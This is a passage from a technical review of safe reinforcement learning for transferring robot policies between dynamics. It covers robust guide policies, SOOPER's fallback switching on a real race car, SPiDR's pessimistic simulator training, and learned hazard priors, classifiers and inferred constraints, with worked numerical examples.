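The tests used Safety-Gymnasium, a framework with the same kind of navigation tasks. The robot could drive forwards or backwards and steer. The first layout had one hazard in the centre, the second had five hazards, and the third had eight hazards and eight vases. In the second and third layouts, the objects moved to new places every epoch (a block of training steps). The budgets were again 5, 8 and 25.

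Zubia and colleagues varied the robot's mass and friction from 0.5 to 1.5 times their original values, using eight values of each for a total of 64 combinations. They first tested every guide without a student or a goal. The table shows each guide's expected cost under the worst of the 64 combinations.

| Random noise in training ($\alpha$) | One hazard (budget 5) | Five hazards (budget 8) | Eight hazards, eight vases (budget 25) |
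| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 805.1 | 862.6 | 536.9 |
| 0.06 | 843.2 | 353.3 | 635.0 |
| 0.12 | 873.5 | 842.8 | 89.7 |
| 0.17 | 780.8 | 692.8 | 725.0 |
| 0.23 | 2.3 | 91.3 | 286.2 |
| 0.29 | 3.2 | 95.7 | 859.0 |
| 0.35 | 134.5 | 271.6 | 833.6 |

In the first layout, noise of 0.29 reduced the worst-case cost from 805.1 to 3.2. The average over the worst tenth of the combinations also fell, from 780.2 to 1.1, so the improvement did not depend on one unusual combination. In the second layout, the same noise helped a great deal but left the worst-case cost at about twelve times the budget. In the third, it raised the worst-case cost from 536.9 to 859.0.

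More noise doesn't steadily make the guide safer. Zubia and colleagues warn that the figures come from a single batch of guides, which isn't enough to determine which value of $\alpha$ is best. They do consider it established that some guides in this batch are more robust than others, because they measured each guide's expected cost quite accurately.

Another result suggests that chance may have a large effect on these scores. In the high-entropy tests, the guide with an entropy bonus of zero had a worst case of 147.4 in the first layout, while the guide with zero noise scored 805.1. If their training was otherwise the same, the whole difference is due to chance.

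The choice of baseline affects the paper's general conclusion that disturbances lower the worst-case cost. Of the 36 guides trained with random or adversarial disturbances, 27 had a lower worst-case cost than the undisturbed guide for their layout. In the first layout, 8 of 12 had a worst-case cost below 805.1, but only 4 were below 147.4. The best results with adversarial disturbances were weaker than the best with random noise, and their lowest worst-case cost in the first layout was 38.5. Of all 36 guides, only the two trained in the first layout with random noise of 0.23 and 0.29 kept their worst-case cost within budget.

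### Why a robust guide can teach badly

A guide also has to help a student. The safety jump-start measures how much difference it makes at the beginning of training. Yang and colleagues introduced it as the amount by which prior knowledge brings the cost of the first episodes closer to the budget. Zubia and colleagues define it as a percentage:

$$J=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{C_{\text{guided}}-C_{\text{scratch}}}{C_{\text{scratch}}}\right].$$

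Here $C$ is the total cost in the first epoch, and any total below the budget counts as equal to the budget. Negative values mean that guidance reduced the cost. If a student starting from scratch incurs a cost of 100 and a guided student incurs 20, the jump-start is −80%. With a budget of 5, the best possible value would be −95%, and this limit approaches −100% as the cost of starting from scratch grows.

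The guide that did so well alone in the first layout, with noise of 0.29, could guide students poorly. When Zubia and colleagues paired it with students whose policies choose actions partly at random, its worst-case jump-start was +195.0%, so under one of the 64 combinations the cost in the first epoch was almost three times what it was without a guide. With deterministic students, to whose actions the researchers had added heavy noise, the same guide's worst case was −62.8%.

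In every layout, every guide the researchers tested with the partly random students raised the cost in its worst case, whichever of the three methods they had used to train it. Most guides still reduced the cost on average over the 64 combinations. The percentage doesn't show the absolute increase, because a rise from 10 to 29.5 and a rise from 200 to 590 are both +195%.

A guide tested alone starts outside the hazards, but when it rescues a student it may start inside one. In the extreme case, a guide that always stands still never incurs a cost in its own test, under any mass or friction. If a student drives into a hazard at step 200 of a 1,000-step episode and this guide takes over, the robot stays in the hazard, incurs a cost of 1 per step, and finishes with a total of about 800. A less cautious guide that drives out within 20 steps would have kept the cost to about 20.

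Zubia and colleagues use the "do nothing" policy to argue that a guide which takes more risks and explores more may be better for training a student. Their own guides earned a reward for moving, so they were probably not this passive. But a guide that is good at avoiding hazards gets little practice at leaving them, which may explain part of the result.

The researchers also trained students fully in the second layout, with 1.5 times the original mass and half the original friction. They chose this combination because it had looked the most difficult. If friction slows the robot in proportion to its speed, this robot coasts three times as far as the original. One student had a guide trained with noise of 0.29, another had a guide trained with Yang and colleagues' original method, and a third learned from scratch.

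With the noise-trained guide, the jump-start was close to −100%, so the robot was safe from the beginning. It also earned much more reward at the start than the robot with the other guide. This is the most encouraging result in the paper, since the student learned safely with a body that was new to both it and its guide. However, the comparison used only one guide of each kind, one layout, and one combination of mass and friction. With partly random students, the noise-trained guide's worst jump-start over all 64 combinations was +86.2%.

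### When the first cost is a crash

In these tests the robot can drive into a hazard, incur a cost for a few steps and drive out again. A drone can't recover like this from hitting a tree. The guide takes over only after a cost has occurred, so if that cost is the collision, it takes over too late to save the drone.

*Robustifying RL Agents for Safe Transfer through Action Disturbances* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2024) describes an earlier version of the method, which used a different takeover rule but had the same limitation. The guide took over from the student only while the current cost was positive. Wendl and colleagues instead use a cautious policy that takes over before harm occurs.

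A designer could adapt the guide by assigning a cost to coming too close to a tree, so that the first cost would be a warning. But the right warning distance depends on the dynamics. The drone in the tree example needs 3.5 m to stop from 5 m/s in calm air, and 5.2 m when strong wind reduces its braking to 3 m/s². If the guide takes over at 4 m, the drone stops in time in calm air but hits the tree at about 2.6 m/s in the wind. If braking is the only option, no guide that takes over at 4 m could prevent this collision.

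Keeping total cost within a budget is also a different requirement from never hitting anything. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, observe that under a cumulative budget, performance declines gradually as the dynamics move away from those in training. Under a strict requirement, the decline may not be gradual, and a policy that always stayed inside the permitted region during training can leave it after the move.

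They studied this with a simulated quadrotor. The policy trained on a simplified model in which the drone takes on any commanded tilt at once. In the full model, a separate controller has to turn the drone to that tilt, which takes time. They prove that the probability of staying safe for the whole flight is at least

$$1-\varepsilon-\frac{L\,(e_0+b\,D)}{1-\rho},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the failure probability allowed in training, $e_0$ is the initial error in tilt, and $D$ limits how much the commanded tilt changes in total over the flight. The controller determines $\rho$, the fraction of an error that remains after one step, and $b$, the share of each change in the command that becomes a new error. $L$ limits how strongly an error in tilt affects where the drone goes next.

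In an invented example with $\varepsilon=0.025$, $e_0=0$, $L=0.05$, $b=\rho=0.5$ and $D=2$, the guaranteed probability is 87.5%. If the flight is twice as long and the policy keeps changing its commands at the same rate, $D$ doubles and the guarantee falls to 77.5%. Rabiei and colleagues suggest compensating with a stricter limit in training. Unlike the theorem about guides, this one shows how much a given mismatch can reduce safety.

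In the test, the drone had to fly to a point on the edge of the permitted region, so any overshoot counted as a violation. The test covered many settings of the tilt controller, each from 100 starting points. Violations occurred only with controllers that were both slow and weakly damped, and these also had the largest tilt errors. This supports the trend in the formula but does not test the exact bound. The theorem assumes that the drone moves identically in both models once it has the commanded tilt, so it does not cover wind that pushes the drone sideways.

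### Hazards that stayed visible

Zubia and colleagues changed how the robot moved but not how it sensed hazards. Its simulated lidar covered 16 directions, and the rays passed through objects, so one hazard could not hide another. The source and target also had the same kind of hazards. For a drone, this change is closer to flying in a new wind than to encountering trees for the first time.

When a drone moves from a field to a wood, the assumption about the map becomes the main difficulty. If a guide trained over a field has no sensor reading for trees, the map has to send "tree 3 m ahead" and "nothing ahead" to the same source state, although flying forward has very different expected costs in the two. This breaks the assumption, so the guarantee no longer applies. If the guide has a reading for trees but trained only over the field, it has not learned to avoid them, and adding more noise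 to its actions would not teach it to. It would need trees in its source environment, or a separate classifier that recognises them as hazards.

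## A race car that starts from a cautious policy

The guide in the last section took over after the student's first cost, which is too late if that cost is a crash. Wendl and colleagues' method, SOOPER, predicts future costs and switches to a cautious policy before the budget runs out. They tested it on a real remote-controlled race car that learned while driving and had to reach a goal behind three tyres.

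The car's prior knowledge has two parts. The first is the cautious policy, trained in a simulator or on old recordings, which reaches the goal safely but by a slow or roundabout route. The second is a set of models of how the car moves, which should contain the true one.

### Adding up the cost before each action

At every step the learning policy proposes an action. Before the car carries it out, the program calculates

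$$\Phi_t=c_{<t}+\gamma^t\,Q_n(s_t,a_t).$$

Here $c_{<t}$ is the cost so far in this episode, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $Q_n$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action now and following the cautious policy from then on. If $\Phi_t$ is below the budget $d$, the car takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the cautious policy controls the car until the episode ends.

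Suppose the budget is 10 and the cost so far is 6, with no discounting. If the forecast is 3, the sum is 9 and the learner continues. If the proposed action leads somewhere the model's predictions are less certain, a penalty for uncertainty might raise the forecast to 5. The sum is then 11, so the cautious policy takes over. It would also take over if the car had incurred no cost but the forecast reached 10.

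The sum of 11 is for the proposed action, which the car doesn't take. The program accepted the previous action only because the car could take it, hand over to the cautious policy straight afterwards, and still expect to stay under 10. So the car can hand over now and still expect to stay within the budget. Wendl and colleagues apply this argument at each step to prove that, with high probability, every episode during learning meets the budget in expectation.

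The forecast assumes that the car will fall back on the cautious policy, so a state counts as too dangerous if that policy couldn't escape it, even if an expert driver could. The forecast is much easier to calculate than the safe set in the fan experiment, because the program only has to evaluate a policy it already has. However, a clumsy fallback policy gives the learner less room to explore.

### How uncertainty raises the forecast

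Ideally, the forecast would be the highest expected cost under any model in the set. Finding it would mean searching through infinitely many models, so SOOPER uses its single best guess and adds a penalty at every predicted step:

$$Q_n(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\big)\Big].$$

The term $\sigma_n$ is the model's uncertainty about the next state, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily it counts. In the example, the best guess of the remaining cost is 3. If the cautious policy needs another 20 steps, each with an uncertainty of 0.05, and $\lambda$ is 2, the penalties add up to 2 and the forecast becomes 5. Once the car has collected data there, the uncertainty may fall to 0.01 per step. The forecast is then 3.4 and the sum 9.4, so the learner may now take the action it had to give up.

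Wendl and colleagues prove that a large enough $\lambda$ makes this forecast at least as high as the worst case. The value in their proof is

$$\lambda=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{m})\,\beta}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar C$ is at least the highest cost of a single step, $m$ is the number of state dimensions, $\beta$ is the multiplier that sets the width of the model's confidence interval, and $\sigma$ is the size of the random noise in the motion. With invented but ordinary values ($\bar C=1$, $\gamma=0.99$, $m=6$, $\beta=2$, $\sigma=0.1$), $\lambda$ is about 6,800. A total uncertainty of 0.0015 would then use up a budget of 10, and the learner would hardly ever drive.

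In practice, the user chooses $\lambda$. The researchers compared several values in a simulated task in which a cart swings a pole upright. Higher values made the agent keep to its budget more reliably but perform worse. The program's model also differs from the one in the proof, which assumes a known limit on how irregular the dynamics can be, like the limit in SafeOpt. The program trains a group of neural networks and measures uncertainty by how much their predictions differ. Networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong, so the theorem helps explain the design but doesn't guarantee that the program's estimates are right.

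### Imagined runs that end at the handover

The drone that learned to fly in free fall made little progress while its safe controller kept taking over. SOOPER reduces this problem by doing most of its learning in simulated runs inside its own model. The simulated car may try any action, but a run ends as soon as the real car would have handed control to the cautious policy. The learner then receives a single reward, a pessimistic estimate of the total reward the cautious policy would have collected from that point.

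Suppose the car has earned a reward of 20 by the time it approaches a tyre. If it cuts close, the run ends and it receives 15 for the slow drive the cautious policy would have made, for a total of 35. A slightly wider line avoids this handover and earns another 40, for a total of 60, so the learner comes to prefer it. If the wider line earned only 10 more, letting the cautious policy finish would be better. The learner therefore learns to replace the cautious policy wherever it can improve on it. Because the imagined runs contain no separate safety constraint, ordinary reinforcement learning methods can do the training.

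When Wendl and colleagues removed these endings, the agent still incurred high costs in the pole task and a simulated race car task, because its training gave no sign that the fallback would interrupt the real run. With the endings, it needed the fallback less and less. Another version replaced the endings with a direct penalty on costs in the imagined runs. The same switching rule kept this version safe, but it learned more slowly and ended up with less reward.

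### Exploring while doing the task

A car that only repeats familiar manoeuvres never reduces the uncertainty that keeps it from trying better ones. The imagined runs therefore include a bonus for actions whose predicted outcomes are uncertain. Some of these actions may lead to more reward. Others bring little reward, but the data from them lowers the cost forecast, which lets the learner explore further.

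ActSafe (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) does this in two stages. It first explores without any task reward, to learn the dynamics and enlarge the set of policies it can certify as safe, and then looks for the best one. According to Wendl and colleagues, several of whom also worked on ActSafe, it guarantees safety and a near-optimal final policy, but may perform arbitrarily badly at the task while it explores.

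SOOPER also has a guarantee on reward during learning. Over $N$ episodes, its total shortfall compared with the best safe policy grows no faster than $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N$, where $\Gamma$ measures how much could be learned about the dynamics from the data. If $\Gamma$ stayed constant, four times as many episodes would halve the bound on the average shortfall per episode. But $\Gamma$ grows as data comes in, so the bound on the average shrinks to zero only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than about the seventh root of $N$. This condition is demanding, but very smooth dynamics can meet it.

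In the pole task, the agent stuck to what was already known to be safe when the bonus was small, and when the bonus was large, it tried unfamiliar actions so often that it earned less reward.

### Five simulated tasks and a real car

In five simulated tasks, the researchers trained the cautious policy under one set of dynamics and then let SOOPER learn under another. The tasks included the pole and cart, walking robots and a race car. In most of them, only a physical parameter changed, such as friction or the length of the pole. The difference was more fundamental for the race car, because the first simulator left out the interaction between the wheels and the ground.

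In all five tasks, SOOPER stayed within its budget throughout training and did about as well as, or better than, any competing method that stayed within budget. The cost figures are averages over batches of 128 runs, repeated with five random seeds, so individual runs may well have exceeded the budget.

It also stayed within budget when the researchers added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to commands that range from −1 to 1. The cautious policies had not been trained with these disturbances, but they evidently had enough margin to tolerate them.

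Another experiment tested the cautious policy separately as a starting point for learning and as a fallback. A simulated robot had to reach a goal with half the radius of the one its cautious policy had trained on. An agent that used the policy for both purposes learned the new task. An agent that started from the policy but fell back on a hand-written braking routine was safe but learned more slowly. Two agents that learned from scratch failed to master the task within 200 episodes, even though one of them used the cautious policy as its fallback. A fallback can keep a robot safe without helping it learn much, so it is useful to start learning from the cautious policy as well.

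The cautious policy can also come from data. For a simulated robot that drives to a goal among hazards and vases, the researchers trained one on 2 million recorded steps, without further interaction with the environment. SOOPER then improved on it while staying within budget.

The real car made 60 decisions a second, with delays in both its motors and the motion capture system that tracked it. Its cautious policy came from a simulator based on simple physics. Across five training seeds, the car satisfied the constraint throughout and ended up earning roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy. A second experiment started from a cautious policy trained on 25,000 recorded steps of real driving, or about ten minutes, and the car again improved within its budget. This experiment still depended on the simulator, because the researchers had driven the car with the policy from the simulator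 to make the recordings.

The car's constraint was milder than a ban on collisions. Each step outside the arena incurred a cost of 1, and each step inside a tyre's radius incurred a cost equal to the car's kinetic energy, so halving its speed would cut the cost of touching a tyre to a quarter. This scaling makes sense for a model car and rubber tyres, but it means the car could stay within its cost limit and still bump into things. A drone may fall out of the air even if it clips a tree at half speed.

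### A fourth tyre and a slippery floor

A limit on expected cost allows rare disasters, as the first section showed, and keeping a running total doesn't prevent them. Suppose a manoeuvre has a one in ten chance of causing a crash with a cost of 50, and no cost otherwise. It adds 5 to the forecast, so a car with a budget of 10 and no cost so far is allowed to try it. A crash would then take the total from 0 to 50 in one step.

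Discounting weakens the guarantee further. With $\gamma=0.99$, a crash at step 500, about 8 seconds into a run at 60 steps a second, counts 0.7% as much as a crash at the start. The experiments report undiscounted totals, which is a stricter measure than the one in the theorem. Wendl and colleagues list constraints that hold with high probability in particular states as future work, along with learning in a single continuous run. The method currently assumes that someone returns the car to a starting position after each episode.

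The theorem also assumes that the initial set of models contains the true model, and that the cautious policy meets the budget from the usual starting positions under every model in that set.

A new obstacle can break the first of these requirements. Suppose the cautious policy has an expected cost of 4, and someone puts a fourth tyre on its usual route, which adds 8 to that cost. If the program receives this information before the run, its forecast rises to 12. It then rejects the learner's action and hands over to the cautious policy, which drives into the tyre. The learner may have been able to steer round the tyre, but the rule has no other fallback. Somebody would have to retrain the cautious policy before the car drove again.

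If nobody tells the program about the tyre, the forecast stays at 4 until the car hits it. The uncertainty penalty gives no warning if the car has driven there often, because its model of the motion there is still accurate until contact. In the experiments, the program also learned the cost function from data, so it could adjust its forecasts after a collision. In the simulated navigation tasks, the hazards moved every episode, so a policy trained on them may cope with a new arrangement of hazards it can already recognise.

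The set of models must include the true one, but it won't if the designer underestimates the simulator's error. Suppose the car stops in 1 m from its cautious speed in the simulator, and the designer allows for an error of up to 20% in that distance. The cautious policy then brakes 1.3 m before a tyre, which is enough under every model in the set. On a dusty floor the car needs 1.5 m, so it hits the tyre even when it falls back on the cautious policy. The forecast may not predict the collision because it is based on the same models, so both parts of the safety mechanism can fail together.

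In the theory, more driving doesn't correct such a mistake, because each episode can only remove models from the set, not add one that was missing at the start. In the practical version, the neural networks can become more accurate as they retrain on real data, but no guarantee covers the episodes that supply the data. The problem may be worse if the floor turns slippery after fifty runs on a dry floor, because by then the networks' predictions agree and the uncertainty penalty has shrunk.

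A designer who knows that the simulator gap is large can prepare by training a more pessimistic policy. In a simulated navigation task, Wendl and colleagues trained three cautious policies, each pessimistic enough for a different simulator gap. The policies earned different rewards at the start, but SOOPER reached near-optimal performance from all three and stayed within the budget.

### SPiDR and the first run in the real world

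The cautious policies for the five simulated tasks came from SPiDR, the pessimistic simulator training method by As and colleagues. SPiDR is meant to produce a policy that is safe the first time it runs on the real robot, and the policy isn't trained further there.

Designers who vary the simulator in training usually require only that the policy meet the budget on average over all the versions. A small example by As and colleagues shows how this can fail. A robot can take a bold or a careful action, and either may lead to a state that brings both reward and cost. The bold action might lead there with probability 0.6 in every simulator but 0.7 in reality, and the careful one with probability 0.5 in every simulator but 0.6 in reality. If the budget allows a probability of at most 0.6, training picks the bold action, which breaks the budget in reality. Adding more simulators wouldn't help if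 they all erred in the same direction.

SPiDR penalizes the policy for relying on the simulator where its predictions are least trustworthy. Several simulators with different parameters each predict the next state from the same state and action. SPiDR multiplies the variance of these predictions by a weight and adds the result to the cost. If three simulators predict speeds of 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 m/s, the variance is about 0.0067, and with a weight of 30 the extra cost is 0.2. If a sharp turn makes them predict 2, 3 and 4 m/s, the extra cost is 20. A policy with a limited cost budget learns to avoid such turns.

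The resulting policy is provably safe in reality if the penalty is large enough to cover the difference between the simulators and the real robot. Disagreement among simulators can stand in for that difference only if the real dynamics are close to the average of the simulated ones, a condition As and colleagues call a mild sim-to-real gap. If none of the simulators includes wind, the differences between their predictions won't reflect its effects.

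The researchers tested the trained policies on a race car (five trials each) and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot (ten trials each). Policies trained with SPiDR met the constraint on both machines. Policies trained with ordinary variation met it in simulation but violated it by a wide margin on the real machines. On the car, they also earned less reward because they drove too fast and overshot the target. The Go1 completed every trial with SPiDR. With RAMU, a competing robust method at its default settings, it completed about 12% and fell in the rest.

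In a simulated race car task, all the training simulators left out effects that were present in the test, and SPiDR was the only method that stayed within budget. The penalty can therefore help even when all the simulators omit the same effects. This is presumably because the simulators disagree about fast, sharp manoeuvres, and the missing effects also matter most during those manoeuvres.

A SPiDR policy stays as cautious as the designer's doubts about the simulator required, even if the real robot behaves exactly as simulated. SOOPER can learn from its first runs that the simulator is accurate and then drive faster. If the doubts are so large that no policy meets the budget with the penalty included, As and colleagues recommend a better simulator or safe learning on the real system. SOOPER wouldn't work in that case, because it needs a safe policy to start from.

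### Where safe exploration stops

SOOPER's convergence to the best safe policy depends on a further assumption, that the fallback's cost from every state is no higher than the best safe policy's. If this is false, the car converges only to the best policy it can safely reach with its fallback. In their February 2026 paper, Yang, Zheng and Li ask how far safe exploration can get in general.

Their algorithm alternates between enlarging the feasible zone and narrowing the uncertain model, as described in the first section. The zone never shrinks and the model never becomes less certain, and exploration reaches what they call its equilibrium when both stop changing. Unlike SOOPER's car, their agent has no cost budget to spend, but they assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result.

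The method had no recorded violations in tests on three small simulated problems. The final zone was 100% of what perfect knowledge of the dynamics would allow for a point that speeds up and slows down along a line, 96% for a unicycle avoiding a rectangular obstacle, and 52% for a pendulum. The pendulum's equilibrium may really be that small, or the program may have missed part of it. Ruling out every impossible outcome exactly would take too long, so the program uses a quicker approximation.

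The results depended heavily on the assumed Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the outcome can change between similar states and actions. For the moving point, the true value was 1.73:

| Assumed constant | Share of the possible zone explored |
| --- | --- |
| 1.73 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 0.84% |

Overestimating the constant by 10% did no harm, but overestimating it by 16% stopped nearly all exploration. The coarse grid probably explains part of this abrupt drop. Positions and speeds were whole numbers, so two outcomes could be 1, 1.41 or 2 units apart, but no distance between 1.41 and 2 was possible. A constant of 1.90 (the 10% overestimate) rules out a difference of 2 between the outcomes of neighbouring states, but a constant of 2.00 (the 16% overestimate) allows it.

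Yang, Zheng and Li suggest starting with an overestimate of the constant and lowering it until exploration makes reasonable progress. They warn that the estimate must not fall below the true value, but progress alone doesn't show when the estimate is too low. They also mention statistical methods that estimate the constant from recorded data.

The initial knowledge mattered just as much. In the default test, the learner knew the exact dynamics in a small area around the point's resting state. Without that knowledge, it explored 0.04% of the zone. The unicycle didn't need it because some of its starting states were already far from the obstacle and facing away from it.

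The method also has to go through every combination of state and action, and the moving point has 6,355 of them. In the worst case, the computing time grows with the cube of this number. Halving the grid spacing in position, speed and action would give about eight times as many combinations and take at least 500 times as long, so a full drone model would need a different way to calculate the zone. The researchers propose neural networks for this but haven't tested them.

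They do relax one requirement of SOOPER's proof, that the true dynamics lie within the initial model. The agent can still be safe without this if the worst outcome the model allows is at least as dangerous as the real one. Suppose the model in the tree example allows the drone to brake at between 4 and 5 m/s². If the real figure is 6, the model is wrong, but the drone stops earlier than predicted. If it is 3, the drone may hit the tree. When a breeze picks up after calm air, it might cause either error, depending on whether the drone flies into the wind or with it.

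## Carrying knowledge of hazards to a new place

The race car's cautious policy avoided tyres, but what it had learned about tyres was mixed up with the route to the goal and the grip of the floor, so nobody could extract that part and give it to another car. A designer who wants a drone to reuse in one wood what it learned in another may do better to store the knowledge of hazards separately, and must then choose a form for it.

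### Places, descriptions and safe sets

The simplest form of hazard knowledge is a list of forbidden places, such as the map cells that contain trees. A description specifies what is dangerous wherever it is, such as "touch nothing solid". A computed safe set, as defined in the first section, also accounts for the drone's motion. For a single tree, it amounts to a margin, such as 12 m when the drone is flying at 10 m/s.

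| Stored knowledge | If the trees stand elsewhere | If the brakes weaken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Never enter these cells" | Wrong | Still right, but doesn't show when to brake |
| "Touch nothing solid" | Still right | Still right, but doesn't show when to brake |
| "Keep 12 m from any tree at 10 m/s" | Still right | Wrong |
| Safe set for the whole wood | Wrong | Wrong |

The description still holds after both changes because it contains so little detail. To act on it, the drone needs a sensor that recognises solid objects and a current model of its own braking. The drone can use the 12 m margin directly, but the number doesn't show what deceleration it was computed for. If wind reduces the braking to 4 m/s², a drone that reacts 12 m from the tree hits it at about 4.5 m/s.

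Most of the experiments below use grid worlds, in which an agent moves from cell to cell and has no momentum. These experiments can show which form of knowledge carries over, but they don't model braking.

### Bad moves learned from earlier tasks

In *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues (2019) let an agent learn from earlier tasks which actions are bad regardless of the goal, so nobody has to write a safety rule. In their main test, the agent had already learned to reach four different goals in a 21-by-24 grid. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for bumping into an obstacle, and −0.1 for any other move. Bumping into an obstacle left it where it was.

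For each earlier task $i$, the agent knows $Q_i(s,a)$, the total discounted reward it can expect if it takes action $a$ in cell $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. The program scores how much worse each action is than the best one:

$$w_i(s,a)=\left|\frac{Q_i(s,a)-\max_{a'}Q_i(s,a')}{\max_{a'}Q_i(s,a')}\right|.$$

Suppose the best move in some cell is worth 0.8. With the paper's rewards and its discount factor of 0.95, hitting an obstacle there is worth −0.24 and scores 1.3. A step directly away from the goal is worth about 0.53 and scores 0.34. The program averages each action's scores over the four tasks, lowers the average a little if the tasks disagree, and keeps the action if the result exceeds 0.35. Most of the actions it kept were collisions, because a collision is bad for every goal, while a step to the left is bad only for goals on the right.

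The program builds a new value function, the domain prior, from these actions. When the exploring agent proposes an action whose value under the prior is below average for that cell, the program replaces it with a better one 95% of the time. In ten trials on a fifth goal, the agent collided less often on average with the prior than without it, especially early on. The method also reduced violations in a small island world with water to avoid and in a Safety Gym task with 12 hazards. In the Safety Gym task, though, a method with direct access to the constraint was much safer, and the result is based on three trials.

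The agent presumably collided many times while it learned the first four tasks, so a drone would need somewhere harmless to learn them.

Karimpanal and colleagues also calculate how good the prior has to be. Let $C$ be the probability that it flags an action that really is unsafe, $\rho$ the probability that the program uses it, $|A|$ the number of actions and $U$ the number of unsafe ones. Compared with random exploration, the agent takes unsafe exploratory actions at the rate

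$$1-\frac{\rho\,(|A|\,C-U)}{|A|-U}.$$

With four actions, one of them unsafe, and $\rho=0.95$, a perfect prior cuts unsafe exploration to 5% of the rate without a prior. A prior that is right 80% of the time cuts it to 30%. If the prior always flags a safe action instead of the unsafe one, the rate rises to 132%, because the agent chooses among fewer actions that still include the unsafe one.

Prior knowledge of hazards can be wrong in a new place if the obstacles have moved. The agent in the grid observes only its coordinates, so its prior identifies bad moves at particular locations. Karimpanal and colleagues tested the prior as a starting point for learning a new one in four altered grids. In three, they had added or removed obstacles, and the old prior gave a lower initial error than starting from nothing. In the fourth, they had shifted most obstacles two cells up and two to the right,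 and the old prior made the initial error slightly higher. They conclude that the prior transfers to some extent but not in general.

This test measured learning error, not collisions, so it is unknown how often an agent with the old prior would have hit the shifted obstacles. The obstacles largely kept their shapes. A prior that recorded "the cell ahead is solid" instead of coordinates would have been unaffected, provided the agent could sense the cell ahead.

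An outdated prior can also flag actions that are now safe. Karimpanal and colleagues say that wrongly flagged actions only slow learning, but the delay can be long. If someone removes a wall three cells thick and the prior still flags every step through it, an exploring agent picks each step with a probability of 1.25% instead of 25%. It then crosses in three successive random moves about once in 512,000 attempts, compared with once in 64 without the prior. Doan and colleagues (2025), who take up this method, describe a general trade-off in which agents that ignore safety can usually earn high rewards through unsafe actions, while safe agents avoid violations but earn less.

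### A classifier for dangerous situations

In *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024) trained a program in one grid to recognise dangerous situations, then used it in three other grids.

The agent trained in a grid of 10 by 10 cells with one obstacle that moved up and down, where collisions did no harm. It learned for 4,000 episodes, acting at random 60% of the time, and the researchers labelled a state as dangerous if a collision followed within two steps. A classifier then learned to predict the label from the agent's direction, the obstacle's direction and the distance between them. None of these inputs is a position on the map, so the classifier can work in a grid of any size.

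The best classifier labelled 92% of states correctly. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed dangers and false alarms, was 0.83 on data from one learning algorithm and 0.77 on data from another. With 92% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.83, the classifier could have missed anywhere from none to 29% of the dangerous states.

Each new grid had 15 by 15 cells, with five blocked cells and a moving obstacle between the agent and its goal. The agent learned each grid from scratch over 2,000 episodes, acting at random 20% of the time. When the classifier raised an alarm, a hand-written safe policy took over. Under this policy, the agent waited if the obstacle was approaching. If the agent was in the obstacle's path, it left by the shortest route and then waited. The table shows the share of episodes that ended in a collision, averaged over 20 runs.

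| Learning algorithm | New grid | Ordinary exploration | With classifier and safe policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | 1 | 28.7% | 6.2% |
| Q-learning | 2 | 14.8% | 3.2% |
| Q-learning | 3 | 12.9% | 4.8% |
| SARSA | 1 | 17.0% | 1.1% |
| SARSA | 2 | 10.1% | 0.9% |
| SARSA | 3 | 9.2% | 2.7% |

Collisions fell by 63% to 94%, and the agent reached its goal more often in every case. In the best case, it still collided about 18 times in 2,000 episodes. The comparison is somewhat biased in the classifier's favor because only the safe policy could stand still, while an ordinary agent always had to turn or move. Some of the improvement may come from this extra action.

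The classifier flags states in which a collision is possible soon, not only those in which it is certain, because the safe policy can't help if it takes over when a collision is already unavoidable. The distance at which a collision becomes possible depends on speed. If agent and obstacle each move one cell per step, they can close a gap of 4 cells in two steps. If the obstacle in the new grid moves two cells per step, they can close a gap of 6 cells in the same time, and a classifier trained on the slower obstacle would react too late. Entezami and colleagues therefore require the training environment to have dynamics similar to those of the new one. They also point out that the classifier can make mistakes, and that a reliable safe policy may be hard to define outside a grid.

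### Inferring constraints from demonstrations

An agent can learn about hazards without colliding with anything by watching someone who already avoids them. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning uses a demonstrator's behaviour to infer what they were avoiding. For example, if people who want the shortest way across a room all walk round its centre, there is probably an obstacle there.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a calculation. They assume that the learner knows how the demonstrator can move and what reward $R$ each route $\xi$ brings. The demonstrator usually picks good routes but not always the best, so under a set of constraints $C$ the probability of a permitted route is

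$$P(\xi\mid C)=\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)},\qquad Z(C)=\sum_{\text{routes }\xi'\text{ permitted by }C}e^{R(\xi')}.$$

Suppose three routes have lengths of 2, 3 and 4, and the reward is minus the length. With no obstacles, a demonstrator takes the longest route 9% of the time. This rises to 27% if an obstacle blocks the shortest route, and to 100% if obstacles block both shorter routes. If every demonstrator takes the longest route, the most likely explanation is that obstacles block the other two.

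A single blocked cell and a completely blocked route explain the same behaviour equally well, so the calculation cannot be used to locate the obstacle on a route. Worse, the best-fitting explanation is always that everything the demonstrators didn't do is forbidden, and a drone with that constraint could only copy recorded flights.

Scobee and Sastry therefore add constraints one at a time. At each step, they forbid the state, action or feature whose removal rules out the most probable routes while still allowing every demonstration. They stop when another constraint would hardly improve the fit. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents the same idea as a balance between the likelihood of the demonstrations and the size of the constraint set. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also builds on this method, seeking a constraint set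 under which the optimal policy respects the same constraints as the demonstrator.

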